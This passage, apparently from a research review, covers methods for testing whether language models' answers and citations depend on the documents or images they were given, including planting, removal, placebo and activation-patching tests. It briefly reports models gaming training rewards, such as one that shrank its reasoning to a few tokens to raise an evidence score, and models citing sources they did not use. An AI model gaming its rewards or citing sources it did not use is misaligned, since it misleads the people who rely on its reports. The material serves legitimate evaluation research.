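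Rewarding citations directly may have more effect. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a method that rewards valid citations and well-supported reasoning as well as right answers. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score in every setting tested. But a judge model assigned that score, so the result doesn't show that the documents caused the answers.

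### Why 57 percent and 14 percent are not comparable

The 57 percent for Command R+ and the 14 percent for Qwen both come from Natural Questions and from retrieved passages that the model had not cited, but the tests differed. Command R+ could attach several citations to one statement, so it could cite the altered document and keep its original source. Qwen was allowed only one citation per sentence, so it had to drop the original to cite the altered one. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the old statement reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases. The models, prompts and search methods also differed.

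The missing control probably explains little of the gap. The control rate for this kind of passage is zero, unless Command R+'s answers varied from run to run. For passages unrelated to the question, the two studies have similar results on Natural Questions, 12 percent for Command R+ and an attributable 10.8 percent for Qwen. The tests differ in so many ways that this similarity could be a coincidence.

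### What a moved citation means

When a model's citation moves to a passage after four words are planted there, this shows that the model can choose its source by matching words. A cartoon summary that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" gives no good reason to believe that he played the Joker in a film. But Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following instructions, since their prompt told it to use only the passages and the altered passage did contain words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits. It is more plausible when the planted words state a whole fact than when they break off partway through one.

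The test also compares two separate runs. If the model used the planted words in the second run, the new citation would correctly report where that answer came from. Wallat and colleagues say that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the decision to cite relied heavily on matching names between question and document, and may happen in parallel with producing the answer.

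A citation that stays the same after a fragment is planted doesn't show that the model used the source. A program could answer every question from memory and then use a perfect entailment checker to find a supporting passage. It would keep citing the passage about Ledger, since the planted fragment doesn't entail the answer. It would pass every planting test and every support check, but none of its citations would be faithful. So an attributable rate of 14 percent doesn't mean that the other 86 percent of citations were faithful.

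Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This could reduce careless matching, but a model might learn to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage and keep citing sources it had not used.

A model's choice of citation can also depend on presentation when two sources both support the claim. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, keeping the rest of the context the same. The rewritten page received on average 0.5 more citations per answer in its structured form. The results were too uncertain to show whether structure affected the model's likelihood of citing the page at all. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so the layout may not be the only cause.

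### When support is enough

A reader who only wants a claim they can check doesn't need the AI system to have used the source it cites, as long as the cited passage supports the whole claim and comes from a reliable source. The reader still has to read the passage or use a checker whose error rate they can accept.

Support from a single passage is less convincing if the model ignored others that disagree. Suppose four of five retrieved passages say that a painter was born in 1874 and one says 1871. A model that learned 1871 in training can cite the one passage that agrees, and a reader who follows the link will find nothing wrong. Goo and colleagues name contradiction and selective citation as problems that future checks should cover. Such a check would have to compare the claim with all the retrieved passages, including those the model did not cite.

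Users can't tell from correct citations that a tool answers questions about drug doses from memory and will miss the next change to the leaflet it cites. To find out before that happens, someone would have to alter the dose in the leaflet and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

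## What is learned by removing or altering the evidence?

A tester can find out whether an answer depends on the dose given in a leaflet by changing the dose and asking again. The tester can also run a removal test, which means asking without the leaflet.

### The removal test

Suppose a leaflet gives a maximum daily dose of 40 mg, and the model answers 40 mg when it has the leaflet. The model is then rerun four times without it. Under the rule of Zhou and colleagues, the leaflet is influential if 0 or 1 of the reruns still produce 40 mg, and non-influential if 3 or 4 do. If 2 do, the case is unscored.

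These made-up results show each outcome:

| Answer with the leaflet | Four answers without it | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 60, 60, 40, 60 | 1 | Influential |
| 40 mg | 40, 40, 60, 40 | 3 | Non-influential |
| 40 mg | 60, 40, 40, 60 | 2 | Unscored |
| 60 mg | Not needed | – | Non-influential |

The bottom row can hide a real effect. A model that would have answered 80 mg without the leaflet might answer 60 mg after reading it, a dose between its original answer and the leaflet's. The leaflet changed the answer, but the rule scores the leaflet as non-influential because the new answer doesn't match the one it gives.

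Four reruns also leave a lot to chance. If the model says 40 mg with probability p when the leaflet is missing, then

P(c ≤ 1) = (1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³

When p is 0.5, the rule has a 31 percent chance of classifying the leaflet as influential, a 31 percent chance of classifying it as non-influential, and a 38 percent chance of leaving it unscored. The rule also uses only one answer generated with the leaflet present. Suppose the leaflet has no effect, and the model outputs 40 mg a fifth of the time with or without it. In a fifth of tests, the first answer will be 40 mg by chance, and in 82 percent of those, at most one rerun without the leaflet will match. The rule would then wrongly classify the leaflet as influential in about 16 percent of tests. Generating several answers with the leaflet present would reduce this error.

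Zhou and colleagues treat such reruns as the reference standard for influence, and use them mainly to check models' statements about their sources. Those statements were often wrong. They note that the computation required grows with the number of items. Testing 100 passages one at a time takes up to 400 reruns.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A removal test shows whether an item was necessary for an answer, meaning that the answer changes without it. An item is sufficient if it restores the answer by itself. To test this, a tester removes all the material, checks that the answer is gone, and puts only that item back.

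If two leaflets give the same dose and the model can't state it without at least one of them, either leaflet is sufficient and neither is necessary. If instead a leaflet gives a dose of 2 mg per kilogram and a patient record gives a weight of 20 kilograms, both are necessary to calculate the 40 mg dose, and neither is sufficient alone.

Accuracy figures can put limits on how often evidence is both. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, study hints that one model adds to another's context, but their formula also applies to documents. Let p₁ be the model's accuracy with the documents, p₀ its accuracy without them, and b the share of questions that it gets right only with them. Then

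max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ b ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

If accuracy is 80 percent with documents and 50 percent without, then b, the share of questions answered correctly only with the documents, is between 30 and 50 percent. If b is 50 percent, the documents must also have turned right answers into wrong ones for 20 percent of the questions, since the net gain is only 30 points. Asking each question with and without the documents shows the value of b, as long as the tester repeats the runs often enough to rule out random variation. Han and colleagues warn that when an edit changes an answer, the change doesn't establish that the original answer was wrong.

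### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many passages at once in random combinations. The tester first records the model's answer to the full context. For each random combination, the tester then calculates the probability p that the model would assign to that same answer, and fits the equation

ln[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

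The left side is the log-odds of the answer, vᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much passage i adds to the log-odds on average. The fitting method favors solutions in which most weights are zero, so if only a few passages matter, it can find them with fewer runs than there are passages.

Suppose passages A and B both state an answer that the model doesn't know. The log-odds are 4 (a probability of 98 percent) if either passage is present and −4 (2 percent) if both are missing. Using all four combinations equally often, an ordinary fit gives each passage a weight of 4 and the constant a value of −2:

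| Passages present | Actual log-odds | Log-odds from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 6 |
| A only | 4 | 2 |
| B only | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | −4 | −2 |

Removing A alone changes nothing, because B is still there, yet the equation gives A a positive weight and so predicts that removing it lowers the log-odds. A gets that weight because random removal sometimes takes B away too, which shows that A matters. The equation is off by 2 in every row because it can only add the effects of passages and can't represent "either one is enough". The weights are averages over many possible contexts and may not describe the one the model had.

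### Removing what a fact-checker cites

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them a claim and a numbered list of sentences. The model had to decide whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or didn't give enough information, and cite the sentences it used. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, then deleted whatever the model cited next, for four rounds in all. They used only claims that the full list supported or refuted, so a model that relied on the list should eventually have answered "not enough information".

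Let a₀ be the model's accuracy with the full list and aᵣ the share of claims that still get the original correct label after round r. The three measures are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

In all three cases, a high score is meant to show that the model's answers depend on the evidence. The name "end-state retention" is confusing, because the score is high when the model retains few of its original answers. The results below are percentages for FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles.

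| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |

By these scores, Llama still gave the correct label for about 47 percent of claims after the sentences it had cited were removed, and for about 27 percent after four rounds of removal. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the four models, but less sensitive to removal than Gemini or Qwen. All four are small or older models.

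Deng and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to parametric knowledge, but some of it may be sound fact-checking. The models had cited only 65 to 70 percent of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence, so the list could still contain a sentence that settled the claim after the first deletion. The researchers acknowledge that redundant evidence can remain. The score after four rounds is a better sign of reliance on memory, because less of the evidence is left by then.

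The test also lacks a control in which the researchers delete the same number of uncited sentences. A model that answered "not enough information" whenever a list got shorter would score well, regardless of which sentences were missing. Ideal offset isn't adjusted for initial accuracy either, so a program that always answers "not enough information" would get a perfect 100.

### Comparing the evidence with a placebo

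A placebo edit supplies the missing control by making the same kind of change to material that is not evidence. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* to test models that find events in videos. The model is given a description, such as "another person is fixing a doorknob", and must predict when the event starts and ends. The answer counts as correct if its overlap with the annotated interval is at least half of the total time the two cover.

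A model can do fairly well on this task without using the video. Always choosing the first ten seconds is two-thirds as accurate as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. When the researchers replaced every frame with black, that model still gave an interval for 12 percent of the questions. After ordinary training on 2,400 annotated examples, it gave one for 78 percent.

In the main test, the researchers blacked out the frames that show the event, which in the doorknob video runs from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. For the placebo, they blacked out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video. They didn't ask the model for a new answer, because a different guess would have been hard to interpret. They measured the probability of the annotated answer in each version instead. If ℓ is the average log-probability of its tokens, then

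evidence drop = ℓ(original video) − ℓ(event blacked out)

placebo drop = ℓ(original video) − ℓ(other frames blacked out)

ψ = evidence drop − placebo drop

A model that reacts equally to any black frames has a ψ of zero, however strongly it reacts. Γ is the average change in ψ during training, on questions the model gets right both before and after. Two training runs that differ only in their random choices can also differ in ψ, so the researchers compared such pairs and counted a Γ as an effect only if it was more than 0.23 from zero.

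| Model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change in accuracy (points) | Γ (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | +9.4 | −0.09 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 |

The last three are public models whose developers trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate intervals. All four were more accurate than the original, but none depended detectably more on the event's frames.

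This does not mean that the models ignored the video. When the original model answered the questions again, its accuracy was 69 percent lower with the event blacked out than with the placebo. When the researchers moved the event's frames to another part of the video, the three public models followed the event to its new position 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the original model did. Training made the models more likely to find the event from its frames alone, but it did not make their answers depend more on those frames.

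### Removing a photograph or a description

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied a simpler test to moral judgments. Its benchmark pairs 8,444 pictures with 21,977 written actions, and a model rates each action's acceptability from 1 to 5. One action is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated. The text alone sounds risky, but the picture shows a concerned older adult and a visibly overheated person in a public place in daylight. People rated the action as neutral.

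The models explained their ratings, and GPT-4o judged whether each explanation attributed the rating to the text, the picture or both. The researchers then removed that evidence by replacing pictures with a uniform gray patch and actions with a generic placeholder, and counted how often the rating changed by at least one point.

| Explanation relies on | What the researchers removed | Share of ratings that changed, across seven models |
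|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 49–66% |
| Picture | Picture | 31–44% |
| Both | Text in one run, picture in another | 65–79% |

The model's rating therefore often stayed the same without the picture, even when its explanation appealed to the picture. Park and colleagues treat this as a measure of sensitivity to the input, not as proof of what the model relied on internally. They point out that gray patches and placeholders are unlike the inputs models normally receive.

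The comparison between text and pictures is also uneven, because the model still has an action to judge without the picture but has almost nothing to rate without the text. The figure for "both" may be high simply because it counts a change in either run, which gives the rating two chances to change. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 63 percent of its text-based ratings and 35 percent of its picture-based ones. If two removals with these rates acted independently, at least one would change the rating about 76 percent of the time, close to the observed 79 percent.

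The experiment had no placebo condition, and one result suggests that one would have been useful. Replacing the picture with a gray patch changed 43.5 percent of LLaVA-OneVision's ratings when its explanations relied on real details in the picture, and 42.7 percent when they relied on details it had invented. Because these rates are so close, a changed rating can't show that the model used the details it mentioned.

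### When two sources would give the same answer

If a model learned in training that the maximum dose is 40 mg and the leaflet gives the same figure, either source alone is enough to produce the answer, as with "Paris" in the example about France. A removal test therefore can't show whether the model read the number from the leaflet.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation that deals with such cases. It allows the tester to change other things as well as the suspected cause. Let D be 1 if the leaflet says 40 mg, K be 1 if the model's memory does, and A be 1 if the answer is 40 mg. If either source is enough, then

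A = D or K

Setting D to 0 doesn't change A while K is 1. But if K is 0, A is 1 with the leaflet and 0 without it. Roughly, the leaflet counts as an actual cause because it would make the difference under some change to the other factors, called a contingency. The full definition limits which contingencies count, so that idle factors don't qualify as causes. Under Halpern's stricter 2015 version, the leaflet and the memory are parts of one joint cause.

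Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this idea into a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other factors that must change before the suspected cause makes a difference. The leaflet's responsibility is 1/2, because only the memory has to change. If a model had no memory of the dose but had ten leaflets stating it, each leaflet's responsibility would be 1/10.

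Applying this account to a language model takes a lot of computation, because 20 other passages in the context can be removed in 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations, and each needs its own reruns. ContextCite avoids this by testing a small random sample of combinations. Deleting a memorized fact from the weights is harder than removing a passage from the context. A tester can instead ask about an invented drug, since no model can have memorized its dose. But that shows how the model treats leaflets when it has no memory of the answer, and it may behave differently when it has one.

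The account also requires equations that describe how the answer comes about, and reruns may not settle which equations are right. Three simple programs could each have 40 mg stored in memory:

| Program | Leaflet says 40 mg | No leaflet | Leaflet says 60 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the leaflet and uses memory only if there isn't one | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Always uses memory | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Uses memory, but switches to the leaflet if they disagree | 40 | 40 | 60 |

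Removing the leaflet doesn't distinguish between any of these programs. Altering it identifies the one that always uses memory, which is a good reason to do both tests. But the other two give the same answers to all three inputs, although only one of them takes the number from the leaflet when the leaflet says 40 mg. To tell them apart, a tester would have to observe the steps between input and answer, which may be possible with access to a model's internal activity.

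### When the edited input is unnatural

Removing the evidence can also change an answer for the wrong reason. Few ordinary videos turn black for ten seconds, so a model may respond to the strange frames instead of to the loss of the event. A placebo edit helps because it blacks out other frames, which look just as strange. Subtracting the drop it causes from the drop caused by removing the event cancels the effect of the strangeness, provided that this effect is about the same in both places. It may not be, since a black gap in the middle of an action might disturb a model more than one during a quiet opening. Jin and colleagues therefore averaged three random placebos for each video.

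Realistic replacements avoid some of the problem. In another version of their test, Jin and colleagues replaced the event with frames from a different video. *Evidence-RL* makes its replacement inside the model, after the picture has become a grid of numerical vectors. It replaces a region's vectors with the average of neighboring ones, which removes what is specific to the region without leaving an obvious hole. The resulting score discriminated slightly better (AUROC 0.67) than scores from replacing the vectors with zeros (0.64) or random noise (0.63).

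A realistic replacement can introduce new evidence, though. If the replacement leaflet gives the dose as 60 mg and the model's answer changes to 60 mg, the model has followed the leaflet. But the result doesn't show how the model would have answered without a leaflet. A leaflet that omits the dose would come closer to removing the evidence while still looking natural.

The test also requires knowing where the evidence is, because otherwise the placebo may remove some of it. In *Evidence-RL*, the score for dependence on the evidence region runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.27 for the chosen object boxes and 0.02 when the researchers substituted boxes around random objects. The chosen boxes beat the comparison regions only 64 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the box may have missed the evidence, or the model may not have used it.

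### Can training make models depend on evidence?

Since a computer can run these tests automatically, researchers can also use them in training. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two versions of each example: one with the full list of sentences, where the right output was the correct label and its evidence, and one with the evidence deleted, where the right output was "not enough information". The researchers used a majority vote among three other language models to find evidence that the annotators had missed.

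After this training, immediate sensitivity on FEVER rose from 43.8 to 99.1 percent, and accuracy rose from 83.1 to 95.7 percent. Ordinary training on full lists alone gave slightly higher accuracy, 96.2 percent, but reduced sensitivity to 10.8 percent. After ordinary training, the model still gave the correct label for about 86 percent of claims when the sentences it had cited were removed.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much the ordinary model relied on memory. "Not enough information" was never the right answer in its training examples, so it may have learned not to give it. With only two labels left, it could guess some claims correctly, though guessing alone would not produce 86 percent. The new training also carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19, where sensitivity was between 92 and 96 percent. But accuracy on climate claims was 74.9 percent, compared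 with 84.5 percent after ordinary training. Deng and colleagues trained and tested the model with the same kind of deletion, so the results can't show whether it would also follow altered evidence.

#### Why the placebo has to be part of the training

Jin and colleagues found that the obvious way of training for dependence goes wrong. They built their training objective in three steps. Let x be the original video, x_E the version with the event edited and x_O the placebo version. For each version, r is the log-probability of the correct answer under the model in training minus that under the original model. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

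loss = softplus(−β[r(x) − r(x_E)]) + softplus(−β[r(x_O) − r(x_E)]) + max(0, placebo drop − limit)

The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative, and β sets the scale. The first term rewards the model for losing confidence when the event is removed. The second rewards it for losing more confidence from that removal than from the placebo. The last penalizes the model if the placebo lowers its confidence much more than it lowers the original model's. Training also includes a separate term for accuracy on unedited videos.

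| Terms in the loss | Change in accuracy (points) | Γ | Placebo drop after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence drop only | +6.7 | +0.54 | 1.65 |
| With the placebo comparison | −3.8 | +2.05 | 0.49 |
| With the limit on the placebo drop as well | +4.4 | +1.63 | 0.01 |

Trained with the evidence drop as its only target, the model learned to lose confidence after almost any edit. Blacking out irrelevant frames reduced the probability of each token in the correct answer to about a fifth on average, a placebo drop of 1.65 nats per token. Its Γ of 0.54 was still above the 0.23 threshold, so judged by Γ alone, the training would have looked successful. The full objective brought the placebo drop back to nearly zero and raised Γ in all five trained models.

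A model trained on the full objective could still learn a shortcut. The edited frames lie exactly where the correct answer places the event, so the model could learn to lower its confidence in any interval full of black frames, whatever the question. The researchers tested for this using videos with two events, asking about one event while scoring the interval of the other. If a model uses the question, its confidence should now depend more on the frames of the event in the question. The training effect reversed in this way in 10 of 11 trained models from three families. In models trained from VideoChat-R1, the effect shrank by half to two-thirds but did not reverse, so part of their response still seems to depend on where the edit falls.

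When the trained Qwen model answered freely, its accuracy fell from 52 to 9 percent with the event blacked out, and did not fall under the placebo. Much of this fall came from refusals. Nearly all of the increase in Γ was in the tags around the answer and the first token inside them, where the model either begins a time or declines, and very little was in the times themselves. The model had mainly learned to say that it couldn't find the event when the frames were missing. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model located events by watching them more closely. When the researchers applied the objective to the time tokens alone, those tokens did come to depend more on the evidence.

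Accuracy also traded off against Γ. Giving more weight to accuracy on unedited videos raised the gain from 2 to 7 points but cut Γ from 2.03 to 1.03. Adding the dependence objective to reinforcement learning worked better. It kept that method's gain of about 16 points and raised Γ to about 0.9.

#### Rewarding correct answers that use the picture

*Evidence-RL* combines dependence with correctness in a single reward. Let s be the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer when a region of the picture loses its information. The evidence score is

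m = tanh[(s for the evidence region − average s for other regions) / spread of s among the other regions]

and the reward is

reward = correctness × g(m) + 0.1m

where g rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as m increases. In one example, the model twice gave the correct answer when asked to count a car's wheels. The first time it reasoned that an ordinary car has two in front and two behind. The second time it described the wheels in the picture, one in front, two behind and a spare, which also make four. The rewards were 0.11 and 0.78, although a reward for correctness alone would have been the same for both.

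Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 67.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 73.8 percent when trained with the evidence score, compared with 61.2 percent when trained on the same data with a reward for correctness alone. But the video experiments showed that accuracy can rise without the model depending more on the evidence. FREAK is a better test of this dependence because its pictures contradict what people expect, showing, for example, glasses with only one arm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 12 percent to a still low 26 percent.

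Models can also exploit this reward. One version averaged the evidence score over every token of the model's reasoning, not just the final answer. The model raised its average by dropping words that didn't depend on the picture, until its reasoning on counting questions was only 3.6 tokens long. That version earned higher rewards in training but did slightly worse on the benchmarks overall.

Greater dependence on evidence can also make a model withhold knowledge. In one test question, the picture is blank and the options for a cement truck's weight are 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, while the trained model replied that it could not determine the answer from the image, which counted as an error. The trained model had kept most of its knowledge, since its accuracy on eight benchmarks without pictures fell by only 0.27 percentage points on average. Its reply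 about the truck would be right for someone who wanted a report on the picture, but it wouldn't help anyone trying to find out what a cement truck weighs.

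## Can a model's internal activity show what its answer depended on?

One program reads the dose from the leaflet, and the other uses a stored dose unless the leaflet gives a different one. A tester cannot tell them apart by changing the leaflet, because both then give the new dose. The same problem arises with a language model whenever a document repeats something the model learned in training, so the tester has to look at the steps between input and answer.

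Anyone with a model's weights can record all of these steps, though most users of commercial systems don't have the weights. The record is hard to interpret because even a short text produces a huge quantity of unlabelled numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing internal values

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers. Attention components move information between tokens, and other components process the information at each token. The last token's activation in the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

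A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number in an activation h a weight and compares the total with a threshold t:

predict "yes" if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > t

Researchers train a probe on examples labelled for some property, which gives them weights for computing a weighted sum of the model's activations. The weights define a direction, and moving an activation in that direction raises the sum. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may never use that information.

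*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate classifier to detect false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.62 for semantic entropy. Its developers say it makes causal interventions, but these change only the classifier's graph of the model's attention and leave the language model's computation and answer unchanged. The interventions also added little in this case, since an earlier graph-based classifier without them scored almost the same.

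Activation patching does intervene in the model. It copies internal values from one run into another. One task used by Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, is to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The measure is the difference between the scores that the model gives the two words before it turns them into probabilities:

LD = score of "she" − score of "he"

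With made-up scores, the test goes as follows.

1. The tester runs the sentence with "queen" and saves the activation at that word in one layer. LD is +4, so the model predicts "she".
2. The tester runs the sentence with "king". LD is −4, so the model predicts "he".
3. The tester runs the "king" sentence again, but replaces the activation at "king" in that layer with the saved one. The later layers then run as usual.
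4. LD is now +3, and the model predicts "she" although the text still says "king".

If patching the activation at "Paris" had no such effect, the tester could conclude that, in that layer, the information that decides the pronoun was at the noun.

Testers can also use patching on documents, and similar transplants can change what a model reports about its source. But copying the activation at a city's name in an early layer is nearly the same test as altering the document. To tell the two leaflet programs apart, a tester would have to find and change a step that only one of them performs, such as comparing the leaflet with memory.

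### Signs that a model has seen a document before

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for traces of memory by comparing runs with and without a document. They recorded the last token's activation in each of 10 to 23 layers, and reduced the difference between the runs to one number per layer:

shift = (h with the document − h without it) · v

Here v is the direction in which these differences vary most, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A classifier used these shifts to predict whether the document had been in the model's training data. If it had, the model could have been reproducing it from memory instead of using the text it was given.

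The researchers tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each on 250 short Wikipedia passages. The classifier reached an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods that used only the probability of the passage's text reached at most 0.55 to 0.60. Choosing passages on similar topics lowered the score by no more than 0.06 in the three models they checked.

The classifier may have detected the age of a passage rather than whether the model had seen it in training. The passages labelled as seen came from before March 2017, and those labelled as unseen came from after February 2018. All the models appeared in 2023 or later, so their training data could easily have included the newer passages too. The labels therefore separate old text from newer text more reliably than seen from unseen, and matching the topics doesn't remove the difference in age. On MIMIR, another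 dataset, the scores fell to chance, between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the origins of its two sets of documents. If those sets don't differ in age, the lack of an age difference would explain the low scores at least as well.

Even a perfect detector of training data would not show where an answer came from. Suppose a model was trained on a web page that names Paris as the capital of France, and now has the same page in its context. It could still copy "Paris" from the context instead of recalling it. If the page was written yesterday, the model could still recall the capital from older pages in its training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that their method does not certify the source of any individual output. They suggest experiments that force a model to rely on either its context or its training, which would provide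 examples with known sources.

#### When other components compensate

Yu and colleagues also tried patching. In the run with the document, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the run without the document, and the classifier's AUROC changed by less than 0.01. They explain that the later layers could recover the missing information because the patch changed only one token position.

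Such compensation, or self-repair, makes it harder to learn what a component does by removing it. If the answer stays the same, the component may have had no effect on it, or another component may have compensated for the removal. The second case is an internal form of overdetermination, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model did not use the component.

To prevent recovery, the researchers added random noise at every token position in several layers at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise in layers 25 to 31 lowered the AUROC by only 0.021, though this was about 20 times the effect of noise in a single layer. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, noise in layers 4 to 8 lowered it by about 0.4. But noise in the earliest layers was similarly damaging in all three models tested, probably because all later layers depend on them. The experiment can show where the trace is but not whether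 the model uses it to answer, because it measured the classifier's accuracy and not changes in the model's answers.

### Which source wins when they disagree

A model's choice between a document and its memory is easier to study when the two give different answers. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models a false statement about the color of an object. One version of the prompt read "The grass is definitely purple," and the other described the claim as an unverified rumor. The researchers then asked for the color of grass and compared the models' scores for 12 possible colors. The models followed the false statement much more often when the prompt presented it with authority.

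The researchers found an internal direction for authority using separate prompts in which the statement was true and so agreed with the model's memory. They subtracted the average activation for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority ones. This direction predicted whether a model would follow the statement or its memory when the two disagreed, and could also steer the choice. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the average difference to the activations for low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 14 to 76 percent. Subtracting three times the difference from the activations for high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90 to 6 percent.

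A direction can predict and steer the model's choice of source even if the unedited model doesn't use it, because something else may determine the choice when no one intervenes. Adding four times the normal difference may also have effects that ordinary differences never have.

#### Exchanging natural values

Shih and colleagues therefore exchanged values that the model had produced itself. They took pairs of prompts that made the same false statement with high and low authority. Let s be the authority direction, scaled to length 1, and let z = s · h be the position of an activation along it. To give a low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority partner, they changed its activation to

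h′ = h + (z_high − z_low) s

If z is 5 in the high-authority prompt and 2 in the low-authority one, the edit moves the low-authority prompt's activation 3 units along s and leaves everything at right angles to s unchanged. The researchers edited eight layers in a single run because editing only one had a smaller effect. They also gave high-authority prompts the low value.

Let p_H and p_L be the shares of answers that follow the false statement with high and low authority, and let p′_H and p′_L be the shares after the exchange. The study reports

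gap closure = [(p′_L − p_L) + (p_H − p′_H)] / (p_H − p_L)

The formula adds the effects of both exchanges, so a complete reversal gives the maximum of 200 percent. Suppose the shares are 90 and 10 percent before the exchange and 62 and 38 percent after it. Each exchange has moved its share by 28 points, or 35 percent of the 80-point gap, but the formula gives 70 percent. Reporting the average effect of one exchange as well would make the results easier to interpret.

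| Model | Reported gap closure (95% interval) | Average effect of one exchange, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% (61–75) | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% (48–64) | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% (25–37) | 15% |

Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. Other controls used directions along which the model's activations naturally vary a lot, which is a harder comparison. In Qwen, the authority direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest of these controls. In Llama, it had only 1.2 times the effect of the strongest control of one type, and in OLMo the difference from that type was marginal. This is good evidence that Qwen uses the authority direction to choose a source, but much weaker evidence that Llama and OLMo do.

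A larger effect did not always mean that the researchers had found more of what they were looking for. When they exchanged values along two directions in Qwen instead of one, the average effect rose from 33 to 69 percent of the gap. But when they shuffled the labels for high and low authority and chose two directions in the same way, those directions worked at least as well in all 99 trials. The second direction clearly affects the answer, but there is no sign that it relates to authority in particular.

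#### Information that is present but has little effect

In another experiment, the researchers took an authority direction from questions about states and tested it on questions about countries, and vice versa. The direction separated high from low authority almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995). But swapping values along it in any one layer shifted the choice of source by at most 0.014 in one case and 0.038 in the other, while changing the authority wording shifted it by 0.454 and 0.492.

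A probe would have made this direction look like an excellent indicator of what the answer depends on. The exchanges had only a weak effect, but that doesn't prove the model ignores the direction. Each exchange involved only one layer, so the rest of the network may have compensated. Shih and colleagues leave open what exchanges in several layers would do.

Directions also transferred poorly between kinds of question when the researchers did use eight layers. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57 percent of the gap, while one learned from questions about colors closed 9 percent. So a direction found for one kind of question may not show which source a model uses for another.

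The method also has limited use when the document and the model's memory agree. If both indicate that grass is green, the answer will be green whichever source the exchange favors. The internal values might still differ, but researchers can't use the answer to confirm what the difference means.

### Edits that produce states the model never enters

Exchanging natural values is less drastic than adding four times a difference, but it can still create an unnatural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and all natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which never occurs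 naturally because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin, outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues found that several common methods of editing a model's activations produce activations unlike those the model normally produces. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It can mislead researchers if the edit activates a pathway that the model never uses on normal text, because the answer may then change as they predicted, but for a different reason.

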